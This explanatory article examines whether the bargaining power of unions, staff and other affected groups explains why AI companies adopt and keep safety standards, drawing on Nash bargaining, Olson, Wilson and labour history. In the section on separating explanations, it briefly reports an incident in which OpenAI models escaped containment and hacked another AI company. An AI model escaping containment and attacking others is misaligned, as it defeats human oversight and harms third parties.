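# Bargaining power of affected groups and the enforcement of AI safety standards

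## What is the claim about bargaining power and AI safety standards?

AI companies publish rules for themselves about testing dangerous models, limiting their release and monitoring how they behave in use. Governments have begun to write similar rules into law, and some unions have put limits on AI into contracts. People disagree about why companies accept such rules and why they keep following them once that becomes expensive. One answer is that AI companies adopt safety standards, and keep to them, mainly when the people exposed to the risks have bargaining power, meaning that they can make the companies worse off.

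A dispute at Google in 2026 shows the difference between asking and bargaining. In the spring, more than 600 Google employees urged the company not to sign a deal with the US Department of Defense because they feared the military would use its AI to cause harm. The Pentagon announced the deal anyway, along with agreements with six other AI companies, according to Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*. The employees had threatened no penalty, so Google could treat their letter as an opinion. UK staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, then took the same objection to two trade unions. The Communication Workers Union told Fortune (2026) that in a vote of its members there, 98% backed a bid for recognition. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that resolves disputes between employers and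 unions, to trigger a ballot. Google must by law respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites a report in WIRED.

It is not yet settled how much of the original request staff can win through the ballot. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), management's legal position is that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts they work on. If that position holds, the law would require Google to negotiate with staff, but not about military work, and pressure over that work would have to come from the difficulty of replacing researchers who strike or leave.

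### Standards, adoption and enforcement

A safety standard is a stated requirement on how a company builds, tests, releases or monitors an AI system. A law, a contract or the company itself can set it. Many standards have an if-then form. For example, a standard might require a company to secure a model in a specified way before release if tests show that the model can break into computer networks unaided.

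Adoption means writing a standard into law, a contract or company policy. Enforcement means making the company keep to it afterwards, through means such as inspections, penalties, lawsuits, grievance procedures or threats to withdraw. Google's response to a 2018 staff protest is an example of adoption without enforcement. In April of that year, about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, a Defense Department AI project. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) recounts that in June Google announced it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI Principles, which ruled out AI for weapons and for some kinds of surveillance. Nothing outside Google bound it to that commitment, and the company later scrapped it. Morningstar lists restoring the commitment among the demands of the DeepMind staff.

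OpenAI is a milder case. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, meaning outside safety assessors with lasting access to a company's systems, close to an employee's. Days later, in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked all frontier AI companies to do the same. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and to take no payment that depended on their findings, but they could not threaten a penalty. OpenAI had made its promise freely, so it could also decide how much of it to carry out. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements, since "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything", but judged that they fell short of the employee-level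 access Altman had promised.

A developer is a company that builds AI models, and a frontier developer builds the most capable ones. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system somebody else built, such as a hospital or a film studio. An affected group is a set of people who bear the risks of an AI system without controlling it, such as employees, other workers, users, residents or the public. The distinction between developers and deployers matters because a group may be able to hurt one more than the other. Nurses, for example, can bargain with the hospital that buys a diagnostic system but have much less hold over the developer that trained it.

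Bargaining power is the ability to impose costs on the other side if there is no agreement, and to bear one's own costs of having none. Belfield takes this definition from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions* (2010), a comparison of American and Japanese labour law. Both halves count. A strike may cost an employer a fortune in sales, but strikers who cannot go a month without wages will still settle first. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis list what tips the balance in a workplace:

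- whether the employer can stockpile its product
- whether low-skilled replacements or a skeleton crew could keep production going
- how strong demand for the product is, and how many replacement workers are available
- how large the union is compared with the employer
- whether the members will hold together.

Belfield assessed AI researchers against this list in 2020 and found that most of the items favoured them. Technology companies' products needed constant upkeep, and the researchers were hard to replace. Low union membership and non-disclosure agreements counted against them.

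Law also affects bargaining power. A government that forbids employers to replace strikers permanently makes striking less risky for workers, which strengthens their union. In Britain, new rules giving unions a right of access to workplaces came into force on 30 October 2026. Google made an access agreement with the union Prospect, and a spokesperson said the company had done so to comply with the legislation, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. Some of what looks like workers' leverage therefore comes from the state, which makes it hard to tell whether workers or the state produced a given rule. The agreement has nothing to do with AI safety, but the same difficulty applies to AI safety standards.

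### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that the bargaining power of affected groups helps in enforcing AI safety standards, which hardly anyone denies. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, argues that how AI's gains and losses are distributed will depend "in part" on workers' power, and asks ministers to legislate for consultation and new bargaining rights. *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (Gutelius, 2024), from the American think tank the Roosevelt Institute, places worker power alongside regulation and calls collective bargaining, workplace law and enforcement each "necessary but insufficient alone".

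Taken literally, "necessary" implies that regulation without bargaining will fail to protect workers. Gutelius's own reasons are more modest. Most American workers have no union, so they need law; the agencies that enforce the law are short of money and staff, so they need workers to report violations; and workers who fear retaliation keep quiet. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts, similarly told Steinhorn that no regulation of AI can succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does. This argument is at least as much about information as about costs. With a good whistleblower law, workers might be able to provide that information without having the power to stop work.

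The middle version is that leverage is the main cause. Belfield comes closest to holding it, and only for AI staff. He concluded that their activism between 2013 and 2019 had succeeded for two main reasons, a coherent shared culture and the high bargaining power that comes with scarce skills. The successes in that period were mostly open letters, research centres and a few abandoned projects. Liz Shuler, president of the American union federation AFL-CIO, has a political variant, in which organised voters press a legislature to pass the rule. According to National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*, she sees great potential in AI legislation but complains that "no one has the will", and promises to press lawmakers of both parties, with the 2026 and 2028 elections in view.

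The strongest version of the claim is that only union contracts can restrain how companies use AI. The labour journalist Hamilton Nolan made this argument during the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. He said that AI is improving too fast for mockery of its output to keep companies from using it, and that most employers will replace people with cheaper AI wherever they can, for the reasons that have always driven automation. He thought the US government would not pass adequate rules, or build an adequate safety net, in time. Charities and academics can speak out, but they cannot impose conditions on a company as an enforceable union contract can. He concluded that "there is nothing else." He expected unions at technology companies to be years away, so the task fell to writers, drivers, analysts and other workers who already had unions.

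Nolan was writing about jobs, and mainly about deployers, so his argument does not transfer neatly to whether a frontier developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, which no screenwriters' contract covers. The argument also depends heavily on his premise about government, which was a forecast. A single law that companies obey without any union behind it would disprove his conclusion. Unions represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025 and only 4.4% of those in computer occupations, according to figures in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). This low coverage does not refute Nolan, but if he is right, it may mean that most people have no protection.

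Nolan has since grown more pessimistic, and now argues that AI is shrinking the part of the economy in which unions can help anyone. In response, Fong (2026), in *Let's Not Confuse Labor's Problems with White-Collar AI Doomerism*, calculates that if AI removed 30% of American professional jobs at once, unions would lose about 1.65 million members at present membership rates, and their share of the workforce would fall from 10% to 8.9%. Fong calls that bad but survivable. However, the calculation covers only the number of members, and some members can cause an employer much larger losses than others.

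### Causes and rights

Many people who hold some version of the claim also believe that those affected by AI ought to have a say over it. Gutelius, for example, wants more democratic participation in technological change, and on her view it would be worth having even if it did little for safety. The two positions are independent. Someone can believe that patients deserve a voice in how hospitals use AI and also think that medicines stay safe because of expert regulators acting on their own judgement.

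One could also accept the claim that bargaining power produces safety standards and regret that it does. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis observe that the outcome of bargaining depends largely on who can force whom, rather than on a detached inquiry into truth or justice. Belfield reports that labour organisers have pointed out that a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate has far more bargaining power than a pieceworker labelling data for the same industry. If such power is what produces safety standards, the standards may well protect the people who have it and neglect those who bear the most risk. Whether bargaining power caused past rules and who deserves a voice are separate questions, and evidence or argument about one doesn't answer the other.

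### Rival explanations

Five other accounts of where safety standards come from compete with bargaining power.

- Disasters: a visible accident frightens the public and officials into acting, whether or not the victims have any hold over the company.
- Policy entrepreneurs: a politician, official or campaigner invests effort in winning a rule for people who have not organised.
- Expert officials: specialists inside government, or advising it, recognise a danger and persuade those in charge to deal with it.
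- Courts and insurers: damages and premiums make careless conduct expensive, so companies take precautions without negotiating with anyone.
- Firms that want rules: a company favours a standard because it reassures customers, or because it binds competitors who would otherwise gain by cutting corners.

These sources of influence can work together, and the same people sometimes have two of them. Belfield attributes the successes of AI researchers both to their being an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and a common policy aim, and to their being employees who are hard to replace. His historical parallel for the first explanation is the role of nuclear weapons scientists and strategists in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. When Google let the Maven contract lapse, its executives may have been persuaded or worried about resignations.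 The public record of a letter followed by a retreat fits both explanations.

### What evidence would separate them

Cases in which a group could plainly hurt a company, tried to, and got no standard count against the main-cause version. Leverage was not enough in those cases, so something else has to account for the occasions when it seemed to work. Leverage should be measured before the outcome is known, by things like the supply of replacements, the size of the strike fund or the share of staff who have joined. Otherwise a defender can say after any failure that the group must have lacked power, and after any success that it must have had it, and no evidence could count against the claim.

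The kind of result also matters, because a blocked contract is weaker evidence for the claim than a new rule. Belfield describes employees as veto players, people whose agreement a change requires. Staff who refuse military work can block a new project by withholding consent, but a testing requirement is itself a change, and management has to consent to it. One of Belfield's cases supports the claim better. In April 2018, fifty researchers pledged to boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean research university, over suspected work on autonomous weapons. KAIST soon stated that it would do no such work, but it is unclear whether anyone could have enforced that commitment.

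Safety rules that were adopted and obeyed without anyone having leverage would be evidence against the claim. One well-documented case would refute the view that nothing but leverage works. Refuting the view that leverage is the main cause would take many, and no number of them would refute the view that it helps. OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators may be such a case, since Mowshowitz remarks that nobody forced them, but they followed several events that could also explain them. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) describes a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked another AI company, a researcher's public resignation from the developer Anthropic in September, and staff at several laboratories urging their executives to pause. Within days of the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development and Altman had agreed.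 OpenAI presented the agreements as honouring commitments under a White House accord. Because a disaster, staff pressure, government involvement and willing firms were all present within about four months, this episode alone can't show which of them led to the agreements.

Comparing workplaces gives better evidence than studying single episodes. If two workplaces do similar work under the same law but only one has organised workers, a difference in compliance cannot come from the law alone. This method is better suited to studying enforcement than adoption, and it has known problems. Workers may organise precisely where conditions are worst, and organised workers may report more injuries, which makes a safer site look more dangerous. The comparison is barely possible for AI yet because there are only a handful of frontier developers and their staff are mostly unorganised, so the better-controlled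 evidence has to come from mines, factories and building sites.

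## How does bargaining power produce a safety rule?

A company that faces a threat from its staff will accept a safety rule if the rule costs less than the dispute would. The two sides can still haggle over the rule, because it might cost the company almost nothing or nearly as much as the dispute. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) calculates where in that range two rational sides should settle. Its theory covers any two parties who can gain from a deal, and one of its examples is an employer negotiating with a union.

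### A worked example

Nash began with each side's outside option, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. He then set conditions for a reasonable settlement:

- No other available deal is better for both sides.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- Ruling out deals that the sides would not have chosen anyway does not change the one they choose.

He proved that the only settlement that meets these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options.

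Suppose a developer earns 100 a year and spends an amount s on safety, which is worth s to its staff. Without an agreement the developer gets d and the staff get g. The developer therefore gains 100 − s − d by agreeing, the staff gain s − g, and Nash's settlement is the value of s that maximises

(100 − s − d)(s − g).

Setting the derivative to zero gives s = (100 − d + g)/2.

If the staff can do no damage, the developer keeps its 100 whether or not it agrees, so d = 100, g = 0 and s = 0, and the staff get nothing, however much they care. An open letter with no threat behind it leaves them in this position, unless it changes what the managers want.

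Now suppose a walkout would cost the developer 40 and the staff 10 in lost pay. Then d = 60, g = −10 and s = 15. The developer ends up with 85, and each side is 25 better off than it would be in a walkout. Nash showed that these gains are equal whenever both sides can measure them in money. A strike fund that covers the staff's lost pay raises g to 0 and s to 20, even though the walkout would hurt the developer no more than before.

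More generally, if a walkout costs the developer D and the staff G, the settlement is (D − G)/2, so the threat wins something only if a walkout would hurt the developer more than the staff. The developer also has to believe the threat. If managers and staff both put the chance of a walkout at one half, the expected losses halve, and the settlement halves to 7.5.

No walkout happens in this example, because both sides know what it would cost and settle beforehand. A settlement reached without a walkout can therefore reflect a lot of leverage, and a historian who counts only strikes will miss it. Nash assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences and that both bargain equally well, but real negotiators make mistakes. A developer that wrongly expects a walkout to cost it only 20 will calculate a settlement of 5, and staff who know the true figure may reject it and walk out.

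Nash's conditions describe a reasonable settlement but not how people haggle. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed two models in which the sides take turns making offers. The sides want to agree because they are impatient in one model and because talks might break down in the other. As the impatience or the risk of breakdown becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's settlement. This gives some reason to use his formula as a prediction, at least for negotiators as rational as those in the models.

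Quitting for another job works differently from striking. Strikers mean to come back, and both sides lose something for as long as the dispute lasts. Economists have often treated a job offer the same way, entering its value in the formula as g. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that such an offer affects the deal only if the person would take it, and their prediction performed well against the usual one in an experiment. Suppose the staff in the example could get 12 elsewhere. The developer can ignore that offer because the staff can already win 15. The usual method would have raised the settlement to 26. If the offer were worth 18, the developer would have to match it.

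AI researchers can often find work elsewhere, but if no rival company tests more strictly than their employer, a threat to leave over testing isn't very believable.

### Keeping the company to the rule

After the company adopts a testing rule, it has to pay to comply every time it tests a model, and by then the threat that led it to adopt the rule may be gone.

A company driven only by cost will comply when the penalty for a violation, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the cost of complying. Suppose a testing rule costs $10 million to follow. A $1 million penalty is too small, because the company saves $9 million by breaking the rule even if it is certain to be caught. A $600 million penalty is enough once the chance of being caught exceeds 10/600, or about 1.7%.

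Outside inspectors may not have even a 1.7% chance of catching a skipped test if the tests run on private computers and the company chooses which records to show. If their chance is 1%, the expected penalty is $6 million, and the company skips the test. If ten employees also know about it, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that it goes undetected is 0.99 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 59%, so the chance of detection rises to about 41%. Even if each employee had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, the total chance of detection would be about 2%, which is still enough to deter the company.

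With these informants, a penalty of $25 million would make the company comply, whereas without them the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. Protecting employees who report violations can therefore deter violations as much as a very large increase in fines. However, this calculation holds only if the ten employees decide independently whether to report. If they all fear the same manager or have signed the same non-disclosure agreement, they may all stay silent, and the chance of detection falls back to 1%.

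Informants cannot make the $1 million penalty an effective deterrent, but staff with bargaining power can add a penalty of their own. If they would respond to a violation with a walkout that costs the company $40 million, the company risks losing $41 million by breaking the rule, and it will comply once the chance of detection passes about 24%.

The condition leaves out companies that follow rules because their managers think they should. It also works badly for the worst accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a penalty that comes after a catastrophe is useful only if the prospect of it changed the company's behaviour beforehand.

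### Leaving or complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a bad organisation "exit" and staying to press for change "voice". Each affects the other, and Lowenstein (2025), in an essay on Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, observes that requests between business partners or spouses are more urgent because either could leave, even if neither mentions it. In the terms of Nash's example, voice is how staff claim a share of what the company saves when they stay.

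Voice is usually clearer than exit. A diner who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked has explained the problem, although the waitress may ignore it. If the diner stops coming, the restaurant has to guess why. Exit is more forceful, but a person can use it only once and afterwards has no voice inside the organisation. Where leaving is very easy, as with a brand of detergent, people seldom complain. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, covers whatever keeps people from leaving as soon as they could.

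A public resignation, like that of the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, combines exit and voice, since the person leaving explains why. But it also weakens enforcement, because people who leave over safety are probably the ones most likely to report a violation. If eight of the ten informed employees in the earlier example resign, the chance of detection falls from 41% to about 11%, and it is even lower if the two who remain are the least worried.

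Some affected groups cannot escape a risk by leaving. Users can cancel a subscription, but they and everyone else still face the risk that someone will use a model to make a weapon. People in that position can complain, but they cannot back up the complaint by threatening to leave.

### Why large groups rarely organise

Nash's example treats the staff as a single negotiator, but a thousand employees or a million users have to organise before they can threaten anything. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that large groups of rational, self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless someone forces them to or rewards them separately for taking part. This holds even if they all agree on what they want and how to get it, because everyone benefits from success whether or not they helped, and one person's help makes almost no difference to the result.

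Suppose every dollar spent on a campaign for a safety rule produces ten dollars of benefit, spread evenly over the group. In a group of two, a donor gets five dollars back for each dollar given. In a group of ten, the donor breaks even. In a group of a million, the donor gets back a thousandth of a cent, although the campaign is just as worthwhile for the group as a whole.

A smaller group might act for everybody. In the group of a million, any 100,001 people who each gave a dollar would come out slightly ahead, even if nobody else paid. But *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that such a subgroup has a collective action problem of its own. Its members also cannot abandon the campaign to punish the people who gave nothing, since they would hurt themselves too.

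Large groups that do organise usually give members a private reason to join. Olson (2008) calls these reasons selective incentives in *collective action*, a dictionary entry that restates his theory. Unions have made membership a condition of employment and used picket lines to control the supply of labour during strikes. Farm organisations have deducted dues from the rebates cooperatives give farmers. Medical and legal associations offer publications, referrals and insurance. The unemployed have no workplace to picket and no job to make conditional on membership, and Olson found no place where they had organised.

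Well-placed people therefore tend to organise first. Doctors and lawyers usually did so before workers formed unions, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. On this reasoning, AI researchers should find it easier to organise than the people who label data for them, and users should find it very hard. Frontier developers should find it easiest, because there are only a handful of them and each has a lot at stake. The legal scholar Coglianese makes the same point about regulation in general. Voters have little reason to learn about policy proposals, so they seldom punish politicians who harm their interests, while businesses with large stakes often get their way.

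Olson knew that altruistic people might act for a group without any private reward, but he thought this was usually of no practical importance. The protests at Google are some evidence against his view, since the employees who objected to military contracts had little to gain personally. But most of them only signed a letter, which is a much smaller sacrifice than going on strike. A harder test of his theory would be whether many would give up pay for the same cause.

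### Who pays and who benefits

*Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) described "explosive" growth over the previous fifteen years in American regulation of the environment, health, safety and consumer protection. This growth is at odds with Olson's theory, under which rules that protect the general public from a few companies should be rare. The political scientist Melnick describes clean air as the classic case, because each citizen gains a little while the costs fall mainly on a small number of companies.

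DeLong was reviewing *The Politics of Regulation*, a 1980 book edited by the political scientist James Q. Wilson. Wilson's four types of politics help explain this growth. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few identifiable groups or on nearly everyone. The AI examples below are illustrations and do not come from Wilson.

| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's term | An AI example |
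|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Limits on film studios' use of AI to replace writers |
| Many | A few | Client politics | A taxpayer subsidy for data centres |
| A few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Compulsory testing of frontier models |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A publicly funded institute that studies AI risks |

Entrepreneurial politics depends on policy entrepreneurs to push for a rule, because its beneficiaries are too scattered to organise. Compulsory testing of frontier models seems to belong here, because a few developers would pay for it and almost everyone might benefit. If so, the public's bargaining power is unlikely to be the main reason such a rule passes. Bargaining power is a much better explanation for workplace limits on AI, such as those in a writers' contract, because there both sides are small enough to organise and each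 has a lot to lose.

The legal scholar Peter Schuck objected that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will be distributed, and his objection applies strongly to AI. A testing law might cost developers a great deal or very little. A developer that already tests its models might gain from the law, because its competitors would have to pay for tests too. People who disagree about these facts will put the same law in different rows of the table.

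Wilson stressed that regulation also depends on the ideas officials bring to their jobs, the norms of their professions and their fear of catastrophe or ridicule, not only on who pays and who benefits. He thought a single-cause theory of regulation about as useful as "a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". If he was right, even good evidence of leverage in one industry would not show that it is the main cause everywhere.

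### Rules as by-products of conflict

A safety rule can also come out of a conflict in which neither side seeks the safest rule. Political scientist Jack Knight's *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1993) explains social institutions as by-products of conflicts over who gets what, in which one side has more power than the other.

Suppose a developer and its staff both want a clear procedure for reporting dangerous behaviour by a model. If reports go to management, the procedure is worth 6 to the company and 2 to the staff. If they go to an outside regulator, it is worth 2 to the company and 6 to the staff. Having no procedure is worth nothing to either side. Both sides prefer either version to none, but each wants its own, and the side that can hold out longer is likely to get it. The resulting procedure may well make the model safer, but a side's ability to hold out has little to do with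 whether its version catches more problems.

Knight (1992), in *The Primary Importance of Distributional Conflict*, argues that an institution's benefits don't explain why it exists unless a mechanism connects them to what people were trying to do. The fact that testing prevents harm therefore doesn't by itself explain why companies test models. Likewise, showing that a union was strong and that a safety rule followed doesn't show that the union used its bargaining power to get the rule.

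### Why a temporary threat calls for a lasting rule

A group that wins a concession by posing a threat has to consider what will happen once the threat has passed. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) studied this problem in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* by asking why the ruling elites of many Western countries gave poorer people the vote in the nineteenth century, although this was likely to mean higher taxes on the rich. Britain widened the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927.

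Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites feared revolution and that promises of money would not have been enough to prevent it, because elites would have had no reason to keep paying once the unrest had passed. Extending the vote solved this problem by giving poorer people control over future taxes.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a revolution is possible in any given period with probability q. When it is possible, the elite can either pay the poor for as long as the danger lasts or give them the vote permanently. A higher q means that payments recur more often, so the poor value the offer more. Below a certain value of q, payments would come too rarely to prevent a revolution, so the elite extends the vote. Above it, temporary payments are enough. A better-organised poor population, which can threaten revolution more often, is therefore less likely to win the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson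 suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state instead.

In its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) uses a simpler model to isolate the role of promises. If the two sides can make a binding agreement, the elite keeps power however strong the threat. It agrees to keep taxes on the masses low and receives a payment in return. The elite gives up power only when the threat is strong and it cannot make a binding promise.

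The same reasoning applies to a safety promise. Suppose AI staff can credibly threaten a walkout this year and will be able to do so in any later year with probability q. The company promises to spend 15 a year on safety but will keep the promise only in years when staff can make that threat. If q is 10%, the promise is worth an average of 1.5 a year, compared with 15 for a rule that the company cannot drop. If q is 90%, the promise is worth 13.5, and the staff lose little by accepting it. People whose leverage may not last should therefore insist on a law or a contract that an outsider can enforce. Google's AI Principles of 2018, since scrapped, were a promise without such enforcement, although their end does not by itself show that the staff had lost leverage.

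The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away, whereas a legislature can repeal a safety law. Rules become harder to remove, though, once people have invested in something that depends on them. The Academy notes that parties and trade unions form after a country becomes democratic and would lose their investment if democracy fell. Inspectors and testing companies could come to defend a safety law for similar reasons.

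How well the theory fits the history is debatable. Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations: the elite's values changed, rival factions within the elite wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. They accept that all three probably contributed but think the threat of revolution was the major factor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* cites 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Rulers in those countries may have been frightened by the revolutions nearby. But democratic ideas could have spread across the same borders at the same time, so the sequence does not rule out a change of values.

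The model also avoids Olson's free-rider problem by assuming that people who sit out a revolution can be denied a share of the gains. That assumption does not hold for AI safety, because a safer AI system is just as safe for people who never joined the strike.

### What the leverage is used for

In the worked example, the staff valued a unit of safety spending as much as a unit of pay. Suppose instead that each unit spent on testing is worth only half a unit of pay to them, because most of the people it protects are outside the company. The walkout threat would give them the same bargaining power, but they would do better to use it to get a pay rise of 15 and no testing.

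Staff can also use their leverage against safety. Employees who own shares in a developer may gain from an early release, and they could threaten to leave if managers delay a model for more tests. Unions can also push for rules that protect members' jobs but do not necessarily make a system less dangerous.

People outside the negotiation may fare worse still. Suppose each unit of testing costs 1 unit of money and is worth 0.5 to the staff and 3 to the public. The total benefit is 3.5, but Nash's formula includes only the gains of the two bargaining parties, so the developer and its staff still settle on the pay rise. The public would gain by paying for the tests itself, if millions of people could organise to do so.

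Much of the older evidence on workplace safety comes from cases where the workers who bargained received a larger share of the protection. Miners who bargain for stronger roof supports are protecting their own lives, while researchers who bargain for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon get only a tiny share of the protection. Evidence from mines can therefore show what organised workers can win, but it may overstate how much safety AI researchers would ask for.

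## Did strikes and unions bring about workplace safety laws?

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that they blamed for low pay and lost jobs. In Nottinghamshire they broke knitting frames, and in Yorkshire skilled cloth finishers attacked mills that had mechanised their trade. They could hurt employers, and some Nottinghamshire hosiers raised wages for a time. But in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities hanged seventeen men at York. Framework knitters also lobbied peacefully for a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

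The Luddites were defending their livelihoods more than their safety, and they won no legal protection for either. In terms of Nash's example, the raids hurt employers badly, but the state made them hurt the raiders even more. Unions were also illegal, so the workers had no organisation that could sign an agreement with employers and hold them to it.

### The Factory Act of 1833

British factory law began by protecting people who had almost no bargaining power. *A History of Factory Legislation* traces it to the protection of pauper apprentices, poor children whom parishes sent away to work in textile mills. An act of 1802 limited their working day to twelve hours, but it relied on local magistrates, who did little to enforce it.

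The Factory Act of 1833 went much further than earlier factory laws. It barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and required them to attend school, and limited those under eighteen to twelve hours. It also created posts for four government inspectors, who could enter mills.

Adult mill workers had campaigned hard for a different law, holding mass meetings across the north of England in support of a ten-hour daily limit for everyone under eighteen. Mills could not run without their younger workers, so this limit would have shortened the adults' day too. Mill owners opposed it and pressed for a royal commission, whose proposals became the basis of the act. The act benefited children, who had not bargained with anyone, but it let owners employ them in relays and keep the adults at work as long as before. The workers' campaign helped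 to bring the subject before Parliament, but few of them could vote, and they did not get the shorter day they most wanted.

The economist Howard Marvel argued in *Factory Regulation* (1977) that some mill owners gained from the act. Water-powered mills stopped when the river was too low or too high and made up the lost time with very long days. They also employed a higher proportion of children than steam-powered mills. A limit on children's hours therefore hurt them most, and the owners of large steam mills could expect weaker competition and higher prices for their cloth.

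The history *The Industrial Revolution* supports part of this argument. It describes small mills and water mills as the worst "in every respect" and already dying out. But a reformer who cared only about children would also have written a rule that fell hardest on the worst mills. Marvel's argument shows that large mills had a motive to support the act, but not that their support produced it.

In *The Irony of Reform*, Price Fishback studied American states between 1869 and 1930 and found that factory safety rules came earlier where the average factory was larger. Large manufacturers may have supported the rules to raise their rivals' costs, or reformers may have forced the rules on them. In coal mining, by contrast, the large companies worked to narrow the rules, weaken enforcement and direct it at workers.

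The act of 1833 may also have cost mill owners less than it would have a generation earlier. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) found that children's share of the workforce in English cotton mills fell significantly before the act, as more adults with factory experience became available. Parliament needed less pressure to restrict child labor because many owners were already giving it up.

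### The garment strike and the Triangle fire

In November 1909 about 20,000 New York garment workers, most of them young immigrant women, went on strike for better pay, shorter hours and recognition of their union. By February 1910 most employers had signed agreements. The Triangle Waist Company, where workers had also complained of locked doors and poor fire escapes, refused to recognise the union.

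On 25 March 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory killed 146 people. One of the ninth-floor exits was locked, the fire escape collapsed, and the fire department's ladders reached only the sixth floor. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) follows the historian Arthur McEvoy in calling the fire a "focusing event" that made people see both the danger and the possibility of reform. Because many people had watched the deaths from the street, the public could no longer ignore conditions that garment workers had been describing for years.

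In June 1911 the New York legislature created a commission to investigate factories. Its leaders, Robert Wagner and Al Smith, belonged to Tammany Hall, a Democratic political organisation that depended on votes from immigrant neighbourhoods. Its other members included Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, and Mary Dreier, who had supported the 1909 strikers. Over the next three years the legislature passed more than thirty laws, although property owners complained about the expense. The laws required fire drills, unlocked exits and sprinklers in tall factories, and strengthened the state's factory inspectorate.

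The strike contributed to these laws indirectly. The garment workers did not win them by threatening another strike, and the women among them could not vote in New York until 1917. But the strike had left behind a larger union and a network of wealthy and professional allies, who already knew what was wrong with the factories and could press for specific remedies when the fire made politicians willing to listen. It is unclear how much the fire would have achieved without the union and its allies, since the legislature acted only after both the strike and the fire.

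### Workers' compensation

American workers' compensation laws are the strongest case against the claim that strikes and unions brought about workplace safety laws, because employers wanted workers' compensation too. Under these laws, an employer pays set benefits to any worker injured on the job, regardless of fault, and the worker gives up the right to sue for negligence.

Previously, injured workers had to prove that their employer had been negligent. Even then, the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had known about the danger, that a fellow worker had caused the accident or that the victim was partly to blame. According to a survey by Fishback, about half the families of workers killed in accidents received some payment, which averaged about a year's income.

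In the early twentieth century this system became riskier for employers. *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) reports that between 1900 and 1911 the number of states with laws limiting employers' defences rose from seven to 23, and the number of workplace accident cases in state supreme courts rose from 154 to 490. In Washington State, court rulings raised the price of liability insurance from $0.45 to $1.50 per $100 of payroll for a new factory with every safety device.

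Compensation offered something to everyone involved:

- Employers paid more in benefits on average but no longer risked an unpredictable jury award.
- Workers got more reliable accident cover than they could buy for themselves.
- Insurers sold more policies, provided that the state did not set up its own insurance fund.

Employers and workers needed a law to make this exchange, because courts refused to enforce contracts signed before an accident in which workers gave up the right to sue. The National Association of Manufacturers endorsed workers' compensation in 1911, and 43 states adopted it within about a decade.

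Fishback and Kantor also tested which conditions led states to adopt compensation early. A law limiting employers' defences raised the probability of adoption in a given year by 7.9 percentage points. A shift towards more dangerous industries had little effect, so the growing cost of accidents to employers mattered more than the danger itself. Union strength had the largest relative effect of all the factors they examined, but their measure of it was indirect. It combined each state's mix of industries with national unionisation rates, so a state could score highly even if its own unions were weak.

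The union result complicates the case against the claim, because unions had campaigned for many of the liability laws that made employers want a new system. In Nash's terms, these laws worsened the employers' outside option, so a deal they would once have refused became attractive. But unions did not always cause this change. In Washington the legislature repeatedly declined to abolish the employers' defences, and most of the change came from judges instead.

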